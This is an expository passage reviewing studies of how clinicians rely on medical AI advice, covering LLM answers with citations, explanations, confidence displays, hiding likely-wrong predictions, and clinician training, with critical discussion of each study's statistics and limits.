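*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a display that supports a diagnosis with retrieved examples. Physicians were right in 70% of cases with this display and in 64% with predictions alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was much lower and hardly differed between retrieved examples, heat maps, predictions alone and no AI. Since physicians without AI also did badly on these cases, the cases were probably just hard. Low accuracy when a model is wrong is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance, as is the dermatologists' agreement with wrong melanoma predictions.

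### Wrong answers with citations

Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary text, can support an answer by citing sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's answer of this kind. The system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches up to twice more if it hasn't. It then gives an answer with the passages it used.

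The team recruited 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

The next table covers the cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both:

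| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians rejected almost all wrong answers that seemed unsupported, but they abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified even if the passage doesn't contain the evidence for it.

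But physicians had good reason to take the passages seriously. In the 144 disagreements where a passage seemed to support CORA, CORA was right 121 times, while the participants' final answers were right 101 times. Even when no passage seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of 75 disagreements. Overall, the participants lost more by ignoring good advice (61 cases) than by accepting bad advice (17), as did Küper's dermatologists. Apparent support was a useful sign on average, but it did not protect physicians in the cases where it was false.

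Physicians changed their answers far more often on CORA's advice than on the unexplained advice in Küper's experiment. Those who had been wrong adopted CORA's correct advice in 64% of cases, against 10% in Küper's experiment. Those who had been right switched to CORA's wrong answer in 35% of cases, against 14%. Participants in both experiments had just given an answer, so reluctance to reverse it can't fully explain why Küper's dermatologists changed theirs so rarely. But the dermatologists rated images, while CORA's physicians answered written questions, so CORA's citations may not have caused the difference.

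The experiment can't establish that citations caused the false reliance, because every physician saw them. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it might have judged a weak passage generously. The 35% figure comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call for experiments that vary answer correctness and citation quality separately.

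The researchers also left out more than half of the original questions because CORA's search hadn't found enough evidence for them, so citations could be worse in ordinary use. On the other hand, the physicians used CORA with Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital could run itself. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly. A stronger model gives wrong advice less often, but that doesn't make its remaining errors easier to catch.

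Chanda's team cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, flawed suggestions from a language model reduced clinicians' accuracy despite their training in AI. In the other, citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

### What the systematic reviews count

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. They counted how many studies reported a benefit, using only those that measured the outcome explicitly:

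| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first row doesn't measure appropriate reliance, because a rise in trust is a benefit only when it is warranted. The second row seems more relevant, but many of these studies compared clinicians without AI to clinicians given both a prediction and an explanation. For example, the review lists as positive a study in which the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. The prediction alone had raised it to 87.7%, and the review notes elsewhere that the heat maps added no significant improvement. It also reports that 31% of the decisions neurosurgeons changed because of the explanations became worse.

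Average accuracy can also rise while clinicians get worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is right for 85 of 100 patients. With predictions alone, clinicians correctly diagnose 75 of those 85 patients and 6 of the other 15. Explanations make them follow the model more often, so they now diagnose 80 of the 85 and 4 of the 15 correctly. Overall accuracy rises from 81% to 84%. A reviewer would count the study as positive, although clinicians now catch a third fewer of the model's errors.

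Some studies include no model errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was always correct, so anything that made participants agree more often would improve their accuracy. The researchers name this as a limitation.

Counting studies also gives a trial with 100 clinicians the same weight as one with five. The median study had 10 clinicians, and Ud Din's team rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. Journals may also be more likely to publish positive results, which would inflate every row of the table.

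The third row is the most relevant to reliance. In one of its two negative studies, 10 clinicians accepted 86% of the AI's predictions, even on cases where researchers had deliberately included wrong ones. The two positive studies were also small, with 10 and 16 clinicians, and neither tested an ordinary explanation. One showed clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar cases.

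Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations during real or nearly real patient care. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw a COVID-19 model's predictions with heat maps while they worked, and didn't change their diagnoses. Another, at three centres, reported a significant improvement.

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies with users and isn't limited to images. It excluded 19 papers because the AI was simulated. Ud Din's team similarly left the experiment with 92 radiologists out of their counts because people had designed the explanations by hand. Both teams wanted to evaluate explanations that real models can produce. But simulated advice lets researchers decide exactly when the model is wrong, so these rules exclude some of the most direct evidence on over-reliance.

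### Showing how confident the model is

If explanations don't help clinicians recognise when to doubt a model, the model's estimate of its own uncertainty might. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested both kinds of information with 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists. The clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each. They worked alone in the first stage, and then with a model that was 81% accurate. Each later stage added information: the model's diagnosis, its probabilities, the location of the tumour, and finally which parts of that location were more or less certain.

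When the model's displayed confidence was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less than in the stage without probabilities, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.023). They also agreed with it less and took longer. This would be calibrated trust if the model was also wrong more often on those images. In Chanda's 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, clinicians trusted confident and uncertain predictions equally. But low-confidence images were probably harder to read, so clinicians might have hesitated over them even without seeing the model's confidence.

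According to the abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust" and led to over-reliance that reduced accuracy. But the increase in trust was 0.10 points and not significant (p = 0.169). The paper reports that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). These figures would make the high-confidence estimate about 30 times as precise as the low-confidence one, while for the other outcomes the two are about equally precise. This suggests that two of the numbers were swapped. If so, the fall for high confidence was either 1.5 points and not significant, or 8.7 points and significant. Neither figure measures over-reliance directly, because the analysis doesn't separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

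The explanations had little benefit. Clinicians reported significantly more stress when the display added the tumour's location (p = 0.015), but no significant change in mental effort. Ud Din and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Practice should have helped clinicians in the later stages, though fatigue could have hindered them.

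### Hiding predictions that may be wrong

A more drastic approach is selective prediction, in which the system hides predictions likely to be harmful and asks the clinician to decide alone. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined this for chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Physicians tended to be more accurate than the model on X-rays where the model was uncertain. Having the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians worked better than using either alone.

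That result came from a simulation that combined answers the model and the physicians had given separately. The simulation assumes that physicians who know the model has declined to answer will decide as they would have without it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure.

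Each clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One random group saw every prediction. For the other, the system replaced each wrong prediction with the message that the model "defers to you". The researchers identified the wrong predictions from the patients' known diagnoses. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. The results for the conditions concerned were:

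| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in this group had to confirm beforehand that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They could also see the model's predictions for other conditions, which may have drawn their attention to those conditions.

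The filter in this experiment used the true diagnoses, so it was far better than a hospital could expect. Even so, it recovered only about 5 of the 12 points of accuracy that clinicians had lost to the wrong predictions. The remaining 7-point difference from working alone wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in untreated conditions was. In a patient with pneumonia, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unnecessary one, so a hospital can't judge such a filter by accuracy alone.

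### Training clinicians, or giving them something to check

Experience with AI might help clinicians interpret a hidden prediction correctly. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the share of conditions left untreated rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by only 2 points among those who had. The team didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people. Length of medical training may matter too. When clinicians saw the wrong predictions, accuracy fell by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. A trial would have to assign training in AI at random to separate its effect from these differences. The trial that Chanda's team cite suggests that general teaching about AI isn't enough.

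Another approach gives clinicians evidence to weigh before they settle on an answer. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this evaluative AI. In his example, a system for skin cancer lists several plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. The two small studies with positive safety results in Ud Din's review used related ideas. One showed clinicians similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, so busy clinicians may not do it.

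*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian project whose developers had trained a model to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They tried several methods of explaining how the model worked, but none satisfied the clinicians. Over 18 months, they instead developed an application with three clinicians, who gave feedback after each of nine infants. A simple graph of the model's predictions was enough for the clinicians to trust the model, because they could compare the graph with their own assessment of the child.

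The graph is an intermediate output that clinicians can check against their own knowledge, as they can with the findings in a concept bottleneck. It doesn't show what information the model used, so clinicians can detect a shortcut only if it leads to predictions that look wrong to an expert. These clinicians had the rare training needed to notice such predictions. Less specialised doctors, who would gain most from the model, would have much less knowledge to check it against.

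The project also shows how far trust can develop without any evidence about reliance. To protect the infants, the hospital let the team reveal each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, so the model couldn't influence those decisions. Clinicians usually can't diagnose cerebral palsy confidently until a child is between one and two years old, so they couldn't immediately learn whether a prediction was right. About one in ten infants in the screening programme has the condition, so a group of nine would include only about one on average.
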